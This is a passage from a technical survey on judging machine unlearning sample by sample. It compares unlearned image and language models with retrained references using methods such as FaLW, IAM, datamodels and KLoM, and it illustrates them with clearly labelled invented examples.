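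The tail figures are based on few images. By the same arithmetic, the middle and tail groups together hold roughly 725 to 840 images at γ = 3/2 and 200 to 240 at γ = 2. If exactly one of two retrained models is right on a share d of n images, and these differences are independent, the gap between their accuracies has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With d = 0.3 and n = 100, that is 5.5 points, so a 9-point gap in a group of that size could be partly noise. The middle and tail gaps are negative in all four rows, but this is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be if Yu and colleagues used the same retrained model for both rows at each γ.

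Yu and colleagues describe the error in these classes as under-forgetting in one sentence of their main text, but as over-forgetting in their appendix and their formal statement of the finding. The negative signs in the table are consistent with over-forgetting.

None of these results counts the three outcomes. The tables contain differences in accuracy, and the evidence for over-forgetting in random forget sets consists of histograms, which show how many samples have each probability but not which ones. Comparing histograms can still give a minimum for how many samples have different probabilities in the two models. If 60% of samples have a probability above 0.9 in the retrained model and 40% do in the unlearned one, at least 20% must have a lower probability in the unlearned model. But some of these may differ by less than the tolerance, and any number of other samples may have swapped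 probabilities without changing the histograms.

### One error counted twice

The double counting in Yu and colleagues' average gap also occurs outside their main results. Forget accuracy and the attack score add up to 100%, within rounding, in 11 of the 21 rows of the comparison across values of γ and in most rows of the paper's other comparisons. This would happen if the attack called an image "training data" exactly when the model classified it correctly, in which case the attack score would contain no information beyond forget accuracy.

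In eight of the other ten rows, the sum differs from 100 by one or two whole points, again within rounding. This pattern would be unlikely if the attack scores had been measured separately. Whatever the cause, the attack scores in these tables are poor evidence of anything beyond what forget accuracy already shows.

Counting one error twice can change which method looks better. These are the gaps for two existing methods when 30% of CIFAR-100 is to be forgotten at γ = 1/4:

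| | Gradient ascent | Boundary Shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy gap | 28.38 | 0.34 |
| Retain accuracy gap | 10.72 | 41.01 |
| Test accuracy gap | 2.16 | 20.78 |
| Attack score gap | 28.38 | 0.34 |
| Average of all four | 17.41 | 15.62 |
| Average without the attack score | 13.75 | 20.71 |

Boundary Shrinking has a smaller average gap than gradient ascent if the average includes the attack score, and a larger one if it doesn't. Neither ranking is very meaningful, because gradient ascent left most of the forget set recognisable and Boundary Shrinking badly damaged the model. Reporting the four gaps separately, with their signs, makes both failures obvious.

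### Why one run produces both errors

Under-forgetting and over-forgetting occur together because samples reach their individual targets at different times. This is the core of the "missing targets" problem that Georgiev and colleagues describe. Many methods also raise the loss on the forget set and keep it low on the retain set, assuming that retraining would do the same. But if the two sets contain similar pictures, retraining may raise the loss on some retained pictures and barely raise it on some forgotten ones.

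In a plain-language account of the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a model that has to forget the Harry Potter books. The model may still be able to complete an ordinary sentence about telephone calls, because it has learned from other books how such sentences go.

Here is how different targets play out for three invented pictures during one unlearning run, with a tolerance of 0.05:

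| Epoch | Picture P (target 0.95) | Picture Q (target 0.60) | Picture R (target 0.05) | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99, faithful | 0.98, under | 0.97, under | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.94, faithful | 0.85, under | 0.80, under | +0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80, over | 0.62, faithful | 0.45, under | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.73, over | 0.52, over | 0.35, under | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.50, over | 0.25, over | 0.07, faithful | −0.26 |

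No more than one picture is faithful at any epoch. Stopping the run when the mean deviation reached zero would mean choosing epoch 5, the only one of these epochs at which none of the three is faithful. SCRUB's rewinding runs the same risk because it also chooses the stopping point by a whole-set average.

FaLW's tail classes may be a larger-scale example of this. A tail class that has lost only a few of its 500 images keeps nearly all its training data, so the retrained model should still recognise many of the forgotten ones. A head class that has lost all its images has targets near zero. Unlearning strong enough for the head class will tend to push the tail class too far, and FaLW's adjustments apparently corrected this only in part.

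Georgiev and colleagues followed real samples through a run of SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each sample, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of retrained models, then computed the likelihood of the unlearned models' average output under that distribution throughout the run. For many forgotten samples, the likelihood rose as the output approached its target and fell as it went past, and the peak came at different times for different samples. When they instead trained a model directly on the retrained models' outputs, samples seldom got worse after reaching their targets. This supports the explanation, since the second method differs mainly in being given each sample's target.

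Hayes and colleagues also found mixed results for privacy. For each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, they measured the probability their attack gave that the picture had been in the training data, before and after unlearning, and averaged it across 100 models. Several methods lowered this probability for most pictures, but every method raised it for some. SCRUB also made more than half of the retained pictures they examined easier to identify as training data. A method can therefore improve privacy on average for people who asked for deletion while reducing it for some of them and for some people who never asked.

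An attack that applies one rule to all samples misses much of this. Such an attack was right about 78% of the time against the original models but less than 55% of the time against SCRUB, which looks close to guessing. Hayes and colleagues' own attack, which judges each picture separately, beat guessing by two to three times as much.

### Which samples change most, and which are hard to change

Breaking the results down by difficulty requires sorting the samples, ideally before any unlearning. Yoo and colleagues ranked the forgotten samples by the original model's confidence, meaning its highest probability for any class, which takes little computation. They then compared the original model with a retrained one. Confidence changed little on the samples at the top of the ranking. It fell more on those near the bottom, which made up most of the images that the retrained model got wrong. Plots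 of the network's internal representation show the low-confidence samples at the edges of their classes, near the boundaries with other classes.

This agrees with the findings about memorized samples. However, the ranking needs only the finished original model, whereas earlier substitutes for memorization scores tracked confidence throughout training. The pattern is only a tendency, since the retrained model also got many of the low-confidence images right.

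The best setting for PeriUn fits the same picture. Yoo and colleagues tried applying SalUn to the least confident 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the forget set:

| Dataset and network | Share the retrained model gets wrong | Share to unlearn with the best Tug-of-War score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 24% | 30% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 36% | 50% |
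| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 40% | 50% |

In every case, the best share was the smallest one tested that exceeded the retrained model's error rate on the forget set. A plausible reason is that SalUn trains the model towards wrong labels, so it matches retraining best when it does this to about as many images as the retrained model gets wrong. However, the Tug-of-War score measures only accuracy, and the attack results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the model's confidence also needed to fall moderately on some samples outside the chosen share.

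On the full forget set, SalUn turned some of the original model's most confident classifications from right to wrong, even though the retrained model still classified those samples correctly. By Definition 1, these samples are very probably over-forgotten, like the 650 that the method turned from right to wrong in the invented summary.

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, seem to contradict the finding about class boundaries. They unlearned single samples from ResNet-18 models with gradient ascent, SCRUB, SalUn and NegGrad+ (which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set). They then tested six factors that might show how difficult a sample is. Four of them did:

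- how much the rest of the model suffers when the method forces a wrong prediction on the sample
- how far the weights have to move
- how many steps this takes
- whether a membership inference attack still recognises the sample afterwards

Neither a sample's distance from the decision boundary nor the number of similar samples in the training data showed a clear relation to difficulty.

Yoo and colleagues ask which samples retraining would change, while Rizwan and colleagues ask which samples' probabilities a method can lower without harming the model. Rizwan and colleagues measure success by combining the fall from the sample's original probability with the effect on test images, and they don't compare the result with a retrained model. An ordinary cat photograph with a retrained probability of 0.98 could count as very difficult by their measure, because forcing the model to misclassify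 it damages the model's knowledge of cats. By Definition 1, the photograph needs almost no change, and forcing a wrong answer would be over-forgetting.

Their strongest correlations also result partly from how they define their success score. The score includes the change in probability on test images, and for three of the four methods its correlation with that change is between −0.98 and −1.00 on all three datasets. This helps explain why test accuracy after unlearning appears to be an excellent indicator of difficulty.

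An evaluator also can't know three of the four useful factors until the unlearning is over, and the other requires attacking the finished model. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) makes this objection and instead computes a difficulty score before unlearning from the model's internal workings. Sorting the samples in advance also avoids circular results in a breakdown of outcomes, such as finding that the method failed on the samples it failed to change.

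Memorization scores meet that requirement. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains why samples with high scores may be harder to unlearn. The model often learns them late in training, so undoing them may take more steps and do more harm to the rest of the model. Zhao and colleagues addressed this difficulty by dividing the forget set according to memorization and treating each part separately. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) argues that the scores take too much compute to calculate. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that, in language models, memorization correlates only weakly with difficulty for examples that appeared once in the training data, but strongly for examples that appeared many times.

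### Diagnosing a run from its mix of outcomes

The mix of outcomes often points to what went wrong:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly under-forgetting, with counts close to the original model's | The method has hardly changed the model | Use a longer run or larger steps |
| Mostly over-forgetting, with retain accuracy near the retrained model's | Too much pressure on the forget set | Stop earlier |
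| Mostly over-forgetting, with low retain accuracy | General damage to the model | Use smaller steps or train more on the retain set |
| Over-forgetting where targets are high, under-forgetting where they are low | One stopping point for samples with different targets | Vary the pressure by sample |
| Errors concentrated in a few classes | Uneven removal of classes | Check how much of each class is left in the retain set |
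| Different samples fail in each run | Random variation | Average over several unlearned models |

The invented summary at the start of this section fits the fourth pattern. A shorter run would reduce the number of over-forgotten samples below 700 but raise the number of under-forgotten samples above 600, and a longer run would do the reverse. Counting the outcomes after every epoch shows this trade-off. If under-forgetting falls and over-forgetting rises by about the same amount, while the number of faithful samples stays nearly the same, changing the length of the run will only exchange one error for the other.

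Finally, the same sample can pass in one unlearning run and fail in another, which is easy to miss with a single unlearned model. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one picture in 100 models that differed only in the order of the training batches. Their attack's average confidence that the picture had been in the training data was over 90%, but for ten of the models it classified the picture as unseen. A list of failed samples from one run will therefore include some that would pass in the next run and omit others that would fail.

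Sorting samples by their targets can also create the fourth pattern where none exists. Suppose retrained models give a picture a probability of 0.62 on average, but the one used as the reference happens to give it 0.75. The picture goes into the group with high targets, and a perfectly unlearned model that gives it 0.62 seems to have over-forgotten it by 0.13. Pictures whose reference values are low by chance go into the low group and seem under-forgotten. To avoid this, the evaluator can sort the samples using half of the retrained models and compute the deviations from the other half.

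## Estimating the outcomes without a retrained model

Anyone who has a retrained model can release it and doesn't need approximate unlearning. A researcher may still retrain models for a few forget sets to show others how well a method works. But an organisation that uses approximate unlearning to avoid retraining can't check every request this way, especially since a useful tolerance requires about ten reference models. It has to estimate what a retrained model would output for each forgotten sample.

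The estimate can come from unseen pictures of the same class, from changes in the model's own outputs, or from the measured influence of training samples on one another. Estimates that take more compute are generally better for judging single samples.

### Comparing with unseen pictures of the same class

A retrained model has seen neither the forgotten pictures nor any held-out ones. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that its probability for a forgotten cat is a plausible draw from its probabilities for held-out cats. FaLW describes the held-out probabilities for class c by a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and computes

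z = (p − μ_c) / σ_c,

where p is the forgotten sample's current true-class probability. A positive z suggests under-forgetting and a negative z over-forgetting.

FaLW works as an addition to an existing unlearning method. It multiplies each forgotten sample's loss by the weight

w = 1 + sign(z) · tanh(|z|)^(1/B).

The function tanh maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. The balance factor B makes the weights more sensitive in classes with few forgotten samples. It equals (N / (C · N_c))^τ, where N is the size of the forget set, C is the number of classes, N_c is the number of forgotten samples in class c, and τ is an exponent, not the tolerance. With 15,000 forgotten samples, 100 classes and τ = 0.15, B is about 1.50 for a class with 10 forgotten samples and 0.85 for one with 450. At z = 0.1, the weights for these two classes are 1.22 and 1.07.

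Using one target for a whole class can give the wrong answer for single samples. Suppose held-out cats have a mean probability of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and B is 1. Here are two forgotten cats:

| | Ordinary cat | Unusual cat |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Retrained model's probability | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| True outcome at a tolerance of 0.05 | Faithful | Under-forgotten |
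| z | +1.00 | −0.86 |
| Weight | 1.76 | 0.31 |

The ordinary cat is already at its target, but FaLW increases the pressure to forget it by 76%. FaLW also removes more than two thirds of the pressure on the unusual cat, which is still 0.25 above its target. A retrained model would recognise the ordinary cat from the other cats in the retain set, but would probably misclassify the unusual one. The class mean lies between the two cats' targets, so it is wrong for both.

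The wide spread also makes z a poor basis for judging a sample. With these values, a probability of 1 gives z = 1.14 and a probability of 0 gives z = −1.71. An evaluator who accepted anything within two standard deviations of the class mean would therefore pass every sample, including one the model has memorised completely.

The weight also doesn't set an exact stopping point. It is 1 at z = 0, so a sample that has reached the class mean gets the same pressure as it would without FaLW. The pressure falls only below the mean, and where the sample settles depends on the rest of the training, mainly on the retain set.

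### A target that moves with the model

μ_c and σ_c come from the model being changed. In Yu and colleagues' pseudocode, FaLW recomputes them for every batch by running the current model on the held-out images. Suppose a retrained model would give held-out cats an average of 0.60, but unlearning has damaged the current model and it gives them 0.40. A forgotten cat that should be at 0.60 but has also dropped to 0.40 then has z = 0. FaLW detects no over-forgetting because the damage has lowered μ_c along with the sample's own value.

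*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* avoids this drift by taking all its targets from a frozen copy of the original model. Frozen targets are the better choice for a small random forget set, because removing it hardly changes what the model knows about any class. For a large or concentrated forget set, recomputing the targets makes more sense, provided that someone also checks for damage on the retain set. For example, if the forget set contains nearly all the cats, a retrained model will be bad at recognising cats, so the original model's results on held-out cats are far too high a target.

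### What FaLW adds to existing methods

Yu and colleagues added FaLW to four unlearning methods and compared the results with a retrained model. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a mildly long-tailed forget set containing 20% of the data. One of the four methods, SFRon, already weighted individual samples, and they replaced those weights with FaLW's. The retrained model's forget accuracy was 62.09%.

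| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | With FaLW | Average gap | With FaLW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 47.49 | 62.24 | 5.70 | 1.17 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.22 | 89.68 | 19.07 | 16.47 |
| SFRon | 65.30 | 62.86 | 2.95 | 0.62 |
| SalUn | 59.71 | 61.74 | 2.44 | 0.33 |

FaLW raised forget accuracy for the two methods that had been below the retrained model and lowered it for the two that had been above. For three of the methods, the result is within a percentage point of the target. (The last row's results with FaLW are identical to those listed for FaLW itself in the paper's main comparison, so those presumably come from SalUn with the weights added, although the pseudocode shows random labelling.)

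Gradient ascent improved much less. The model still correctly classified nearly 90% of the forget set, and its retain accuracy fell from 96.66% to 90.63%, while the retrained model's was 99.95%. The weight can at most double the loss on a sample, and it doesn't protect the retained data. FaLW can adjust how strongly a method forgets each sample if the method already works fairly well, but it can't fix one that is badly tuned or never trains on the retain set.

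These results are all scores over whole sets, and they would look just as good if errors like those on the two cats cancelled out. Yu and colleagues had a retrained model, so they could have counted how often z had the same sign as the true deviation, but they did not report this. FaLW's success at matching forget accuracy is therefore weak evidence that z identifies the right samples.

Yu and colleagues tested their choice of a normal distribution against a beta distribution. Values of a beta distribution lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, whereas a normal distribution has no limits. The beta version did worse, with an average gap of 1.06 compared with 0.33 for the normal version on CIFAR-100, and 0.91 compared with 0.35 on Tiny-ImageNet. They found that the beta version's weights fluctuated erratically, probably because of errors in estimating the distribution's two parameters.

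The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution, because the beta version also replaces tanh(|z|) with 2(F(p) − 0.5), where F(p) is the share of the distribution below p. Even with a normal distribution, this formula would give 0.68 at one standard deviation above the mean, where tanh(|z|) gives 0.76. The result supports FaLW's default setting, but doesn't show that the probabilities are close to normal.

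For a random forget set, the underlying assumption does hold for each class as a group. The forgotten cats and the held-out cats are then random draws from the same collection, and a retrained model has seen neither, so its probabilities for the two groups should have similar distributions. An evaluator can compare the two groups' histograms in the unlearned model. This works less well if the forgotten pictures are alike, such as dogs that all face in one direction, because the held-out dogs then differ from them as a group. The comparison also requires labelled held-out images of every class, a dependence that Yu and colleagues call FaLW's main limitation.

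*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also judges whole groups of samples. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, to test whether the model's outputs on a subset show the dependence that training produces. The test needs no retrained model and reliably separated subsets of the training data from subsets outside it. But a subset that passes can still contain under-forgotten and over-forgotten samples.

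### Scoring the change in each sample

The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper, published in 2024, included a completeness score for single samples. The score averages two components and needs only the original model, the unlearned model and some held-out images.

The first component compares the sample with the held-out images in each model. For each of the two models, Wang and colleagues convert the held-out true-class probabilities to log-odds and fit a normal distribution. They then calculate h, the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds the sample's own log-odds. If h is near 0, the model is far more confident on the sample than on unseen images. The component is

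(1 + h_unlearned − h_original) / 2.

The second component is the probability that a held-out image's log-odds would have risen more, or fallen less, than the sample's did. Wang and colleagues repeat the calculation with probabilities instead of log-odds, using a measure of spread that outliers affect less, then average the two results.

An invented sample starts at log-odds of 5, and a retrained model would give it 2. The held-out images have mean log-odds of 2 in both models, with a standard deviation of 2. Their changes between the two models average zero, with a spread of 0.5 in log-odds and 0.05 in probability.

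| Result of unlearning | Log-odds afterwards | First component | Second component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Faithful forgetting | 2 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Over-forgetting | −3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The over-forgotten sample gets the highest score because a higher score means that the model's confidence has fallen further, not that it is closer to the retrained model's. For an ordinary picture, where the confidence needs almost no change, the score stays near 0.50 even if unlearning was perfect.

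Wang and colleagues tried to produce misleading scores by relabelling every airplane in CIFAR-10 as a car and fine-tuning the original model on the new labels. The airplanes' scores rose above those of the retained classes. The manipulation was detectable only from the scores of the retained images, because the model had become worse at recognising cars.

### How well the score recognises real retraining

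To test the score, Wang and colleagues used retrained models as the unlearned ones, so that every forgotten sample really was gone. They set a threshold so strict that at most one retained sample in 100,000 would count as forgotten, and measured the share of forgotten samples above it. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used records of purchases, hospital stays and locations. The shares are in percent:

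| Forget set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Purchases | Hospital | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random samples | 13.7 | 59.2 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 56.5 |
| Part of one class | 21.1 | 76.3 | 29.0 | 41.6 | 75.5 |
| One whole class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 |

The score is almost perfect for whole classes, where the retrained model was trained on nothing similar. For random samples, it misses most of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10, although it does better than the membership inference attacks it was compared with. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because many random samples are so ordinary that the original and retrained models produce similar outputs for them, and no measure of this kind could show that they were removed.

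They also checked whether the score reflects partial forgetting. They retrained a CIFAR-10 model without five of the classes, then fine-tuned it on four of those for increasing numbers of epochs, so that it had learned each to a different degree. The correlation between the score and the degree of forgetting was 0.83, compared with 0.03 for a leading membership inference attack. But this experiment used whole classes, the easiest case in the table.

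### When later requests disturb earlier ones

Deletion requests keep arriving, and each round of unlearning changes the weights again. Wang and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes one after another, starting with airplanes and then cars. After the first request, fine-tuning, gradient ascent and two other methods each had more than 30% of the airplanes above the threshold. This share fell markedly after the cars were removed, then recovered for several methods as birds, cats and deer were removed. With retraining, it stayed near 100% throughout.

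Wang and colleagues conclude that later updates can reactivate samples the model had forgotten. They suggest that removing cars, which look somewhat like airplanes, made the model less able to tell the two apart. Another possible explanation is that the threshold rose, since it depends on the highest-scoring retained samples. If removing cars made the model worse on a few retained trucks, their scores would rise and push the threshold up. Fewer airplanes would then be above it, even if the model's output for every airplane stayed the same. Comparing the airplanes' true-class probabilities before and after the second request would distinguish between the two explanations.

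Whichever explanation is right, a sample that passes after one unlearning request may fail after the next, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison for earlier forget sets after each request. The reference also changes, because after the second request it is a model retrained without either class.

### The newer version of the score

In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), which replaces the completeness score with the membership score, on which 0 means completely unlearned. IAM needs at least one "shadow model", trained on similar data but not on the sample in question.

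IAM fills in m steps between the shadow model's response r_s and the original model's response r_o. The response at step i is

r_i = ((m − i) · r_s + (i − 1) · r_o) / (m − 1).

If q_i is the estimated probability that the unlearned model's response exceeds the responses at step i, the score is the weighted average

(1·q_1 + 2·q_2 + … + (m − 1)·q_(m−1)) / (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)).

Wang and colleagues used 100 steps and again tested the method on models retrained without 500 random samples. They measured success as the chance that a random retained sample scores higher than a random forgotten one, so guessing would give 50%.

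| Dataset | Original model's test accuracy (%) | IAM with one shadow model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72 | 91 |
| CINIC-10 | 86 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 67 |

IAM does worse where the original model generalises better, because the forgotten samples then look more like retained ones. Using up to 128 shadow models on CIFAR-100 brought little improvement. A mismatched shadow model lowered the result only slightly, from 67% to 65%, when Wang and colleagues judged CIFAR-10 samples with one trained on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but also contains newer images from another source.

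To test intermediate scores, they trained shadow models further on the original training data and saved 20 checkpoints. They assigned every training sample the same true score at each checkpoint, such as 5/20 at the fifth. The rank correlation with IAM's scores was 0.48 on CIFAR-10, 0.65 on CINIC-10 and 0.71 on CIFAR-100. However, the assigned scores are accurate only if a model learns all samples at the same rate. A shadow model may classify an ordinary cat confidently from the start but need forty epochs to memorise a mislabelled one, so part of the disagreement may come from errors in the assigned scores.

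IAM showed clear under-forgetting in five of seven approximate methods used to remove a whole class from CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues had set the threshold for concern at 0.10. The forgotten samples scored an average of 0.01 after retraining, 0.32 after fine-tuning and 0.59 after gradient ascent.

They acknowledge that training even one shadow model may take more compute than exact unlearning would. But the same shadow model can serve many requests, as long as its training data didn't include the samples in question. Subtracting the shadow model's true-class probability from the unlearned model's also gives a rough estimate of the signed deviation, which the score leaves out. With a single shadow model, this estimate has all the noise of a single retrained reference, plus any error from the difference in training data.

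### Predicting the retrained output from influences

Georgiev and colleagues estimate a separate target for each sample, which addresses the "missing targets" problem directly. They use datamodels, which predict how a model would respond to a picture if its training data were different. For a picture x and a training set S′, a linear datamodel has the form

output for x ≈ β_0 + the sum of β_i(x) over all samples i in S′.

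The coefficient β_i(x) is the influence of training sample i on the output for x. To predict the effect of retraining without the forget set F, start from the original model's actual output and subtract the influences of the forgotten samples:

predicted retrained output for x = original output for x − the sum of β_i(x) over all i in F.

To estimate the coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images, and recorded their outputs. They then used regression to find the coefficients that best predict each output from the list of images used in training. The regression included a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, since most training images have almost no effect on the output for any particular picture.

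On CIFAR-10, the predicted outputs closely matched those of actually retrained models. This was true of the forgotten and retained pictures shown as examples and, as measured by KLoM, of almost all pictures.

### Why influences between samples matter

The largest coefficient for a training picture is usually the picture's own, which corresponds to its memorization score. Predictions from this coefficient alone fail for groups of related pictures, as the 95th percentiles of KLoM showed. Georgiev and colleagues found that scaling the coefficients up or down doesn't fix the error.

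For example, suppose the training data has two nearly identical pictures, A and B. A model trained on at least one of them gives A log-odds of 4, and a model trained on neither gives it 0. In random halves of the data, including A raises its log-odds by 4 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present, or by 2 on average. The same holds for B, so both coefficients are 2. Here are the predictions for A:

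| Pictures deleted | True log-odds after retraining | Predicted from A's own coefficient | Predicted from all coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 (probability 0.50) | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) |
| A only | 4 (probability 0.98) | 2 (0.88) | 2 (0.88) |

When both pictures are removed, the full datamodel is right, but the one that ignores B sets the target far too high, so an unlearned model that still gave A a probability of 0.88 would wrongly seem faithful. When only A is removed, both predictions are too low, and a perfectly unlearned model would seem to have under-forgotten A by 0.10. A linear datamodel handles related pictures much better than separate memorization scores do, but it can't represent how one copy makes the other redundant.

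The method also gives little information about how much retrained models vary. It subtracts the same amount from every original model's output in log-odds, so the predictions have the same spread as the original outputs. For a memorised picture, the original models may agree closely while retrained ones do not. A prediction interval from these estimates would then be too narrow, and correct unlearning would fail the test too often.

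### The compute that datamodels take

A run on half the images takes about half as much compute as a full one if the number of epochs is the same. The 20,000 runs therefore take roughly as much compute as 10,000 full retrainings, which is far too much for a single request. But the coefficients don't depend on the forget set, so an evaluator can reuse them for later requests. Georgiev and colleagues also found that 1,000 models, equivalent to about 500 full retrainings, are enough for effective unlearning. An evaluator who would otherwise train ten reference models for each forget set would save compute after about 50 forget sets.

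TRAK estimates the coefficients in a different way, with about a thousandth of the compute. It approximates each training sample's influence from fewer trained models instead of measuring it through thousands of new training runs. By the same calculation, TRAK takes as much compute as about ten full retrainings, so it would save this evaluator compute from the second forget set onwards. Its predictions are less accurate than those of regression-based datamodels, and unlearning with them gave worse KLoM scores, though still clearly better than those of the earlier methods.

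The experiments used datasets with 10 and 17 classes. Predicting every class's output would take far more work for a dataset with a thousand classes. The experiments also tested only one unlearning request at a time, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that after many rounds of unlearning, the model may have changed so much that the coefficients need recalibrating.

### Oracle matching

Targets can be used to guide unlearning as well as to evaluate it. In oracle matching, Georgiev and colleagues fine-tune the original model to reduce the squared difference between its raw scores and the retrained model's, on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. They first used real retrained outputs, to find out how well unlearning could work if the targets were known. On forgotten, retained and unseen images, the resulting model came close to a retrained one, with less than 5% of the compute of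 full retraining. An ordinary retraining run that was stopped early needed more than 60% of the compute of full retraining to do equally well on the forget set.

Matching the targets required only a small sample of the retained images, as little as about 4% of the training data, but it also required the forgotten images. A small linear regression with 100 data points in 400 dimensions, five of them to be forgotten, shows why. Less than 0.01% of the weight change needed lay in directions that the retained points cover, so matching the targets on those points alone made almost no progress.

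Datamodel matching replaces the real retrained outputs with predicted ones, which makes the procedure usable in practice. It worked nearly as well as matching the real outputs. The largest remaining errors were on a small share of the retained images, probably because the fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to them. The 5% figure excludes the compute for the datamodels, as is usual in this field for one-off preparation. The paper also appeared under the title *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*.

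### Choosing a substitute

The choice of method depends mainly on the forget set and on how many requests are likely to follow. For a single random forget set, comparing forgotten with held-out samples class by class takes little compute and is reasonably sound, but its conclusions apply only to groups. If a suitable shadow model already exists, it can be used to find which samples still have too much influence. For repeated requests, or for groups of related pictures, only datamodels account for how the forgotten samples affect one another, and TRAK is the natural method to try first.

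Evaluators should judge unlearning with real retrained models or with a different estimate from the one that guided it. A model trained to match a datamodel's predictions will also match their errors, and FaLW would look good when judged by its own z for the same reason.

When retraining isn't feasible, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest reasonable substitute for the retrained model and stating what it is. A report should therefore call the outcomes estimates and give the substitute's error rate from a case where someone did retrain.

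### Checking the substitute on a small retrained case

Such a case might use a smaller network with the same data and a forget set of the same type as the real request. Shrinking the dataset instead would remove similar pictures and thereby change the targets. For CIFAR-10, the precomputed models in Data-Unlearn-Bench make it possible to run the check without training any reference models. The evaluator finds the true outcomes from the retrained models, then the estimated ones from the substitute, and counts how often they agree. Here is an invented result for 1,000 forgotten samples:

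| True outcome | Estimated under-forgotten | Estimated faithful | Estimated over-forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgotten (200) | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Faithful (650) | 60 | 540 | 50 |
| Over-forgotten (150) | 5 | 85 | 60 |

The substitute classifies 690 samples correctly, or 69%, which is hardly better than the 65% achieved by calling every sample faithful. It finds only 90 of the 200 under-forgotten samples, so a low count in the real case would be weak evidence that few samples are under-forgotten. Of the 155 samples it calls under-forgotten, 90 actually are, so it could still help to choose samples for closer inspection.

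The original model and a newly retrained one are also useful controls. The substitute should find many under-forgotten samples in the original model and hardly any errors in the retrained one. In the cat example, FaLW's z with a cut-off of two standard deviations would fail the first check because it would flag no samples in the original model.

The small case also needs several retrained models, or the evaluator may mistake noise in the reference for error in the substitute. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned invented facts and then had to forget some of them. Rebuilding the retrained reference shifted the results for single facts by up to 0.93 in log-probability at the 90th percentile, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The evaluator cannot expect a substitute to predict one retrained model more closely than a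 second retrained model would.

A small network also memorises less than a large one, so the check may contain too few of the samples that are hardest to judge. An organisation that retrains its model on a regular schedule can also compare its earlier estimates with the outputs of the next scheduled model, which will have been trained without the deleted samples. This comparison takes almost no extra work. New training data may explain some of the differences, but it would not explain why the estimates consistently missed one kind of under-forgotten sample, if they did.

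## Applying the comparison to language models

A language model acts as a classifier at every step, giving each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The token that comes next in the training text corresponds to the true class. But a forgotten sample is a whole answer or article, and other wordings can express the same fact, so no single number is the obvious counterpart of the true-class probability. An evaluator has to choose one, and the choice can change the outcome.

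### Which probability to compare

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the correct earlier tokens. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, so *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, raises it to the power 1/|a|, where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An evaluator can also compare the log-odds of each token separately.

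Suppose a 20-token answer has 19 tokens of ordinary wording and one that names an author's birthplace. A retrained model gives each wording token a probability of 0.80 and the birthplace 0.02. Two unlearned models, U and V, still give the birthplace 0.40. V has also become worse at the wording and gives each of those tokens 0.70.

| Measure | Retrained | Deviation of U | Deviation of V |
|---|---|---|---|
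| Probability of the whole answer | 0.0003 | +0.005 | +0.0002 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.67 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Probability of the birthplace token | 0.02 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Mean log-odds over all tokens | 1.12 | +0.17 | −0.34 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, both models pass on whole-answer probability, because long answers have probabilities so close to 0 that the deviation is tiny. With length normalisation, U fails but V still passes, because V's poorer wording masks the fact it retains. On mean log-odds, V even seems to have over-forgotten the answer. Only the birthplace token shows that both models retain the fact. An evaluator should therefore mark the tokens that carry the fact and judge them separately. If the birthplace occurs twice in a text, the evaluator should use the first mention, since any model can copy the second from the first.

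### A token-level KLoM

Rinberg and colleagues propose extending KLoM, which compares a sample's log-odds across many retrained and unlearned models, to text. At each position t, they would compute the log-odds of the correct next token, always giving the model the true preceding text (a procedure called teacher forcing). If P_t is the histogram of these values for the retrained models and Q_t the one for the unlearned models, the score of a text with T positions is

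KLoM(x) = (1/T) · Σ KL(P_t ‖ Q_t),

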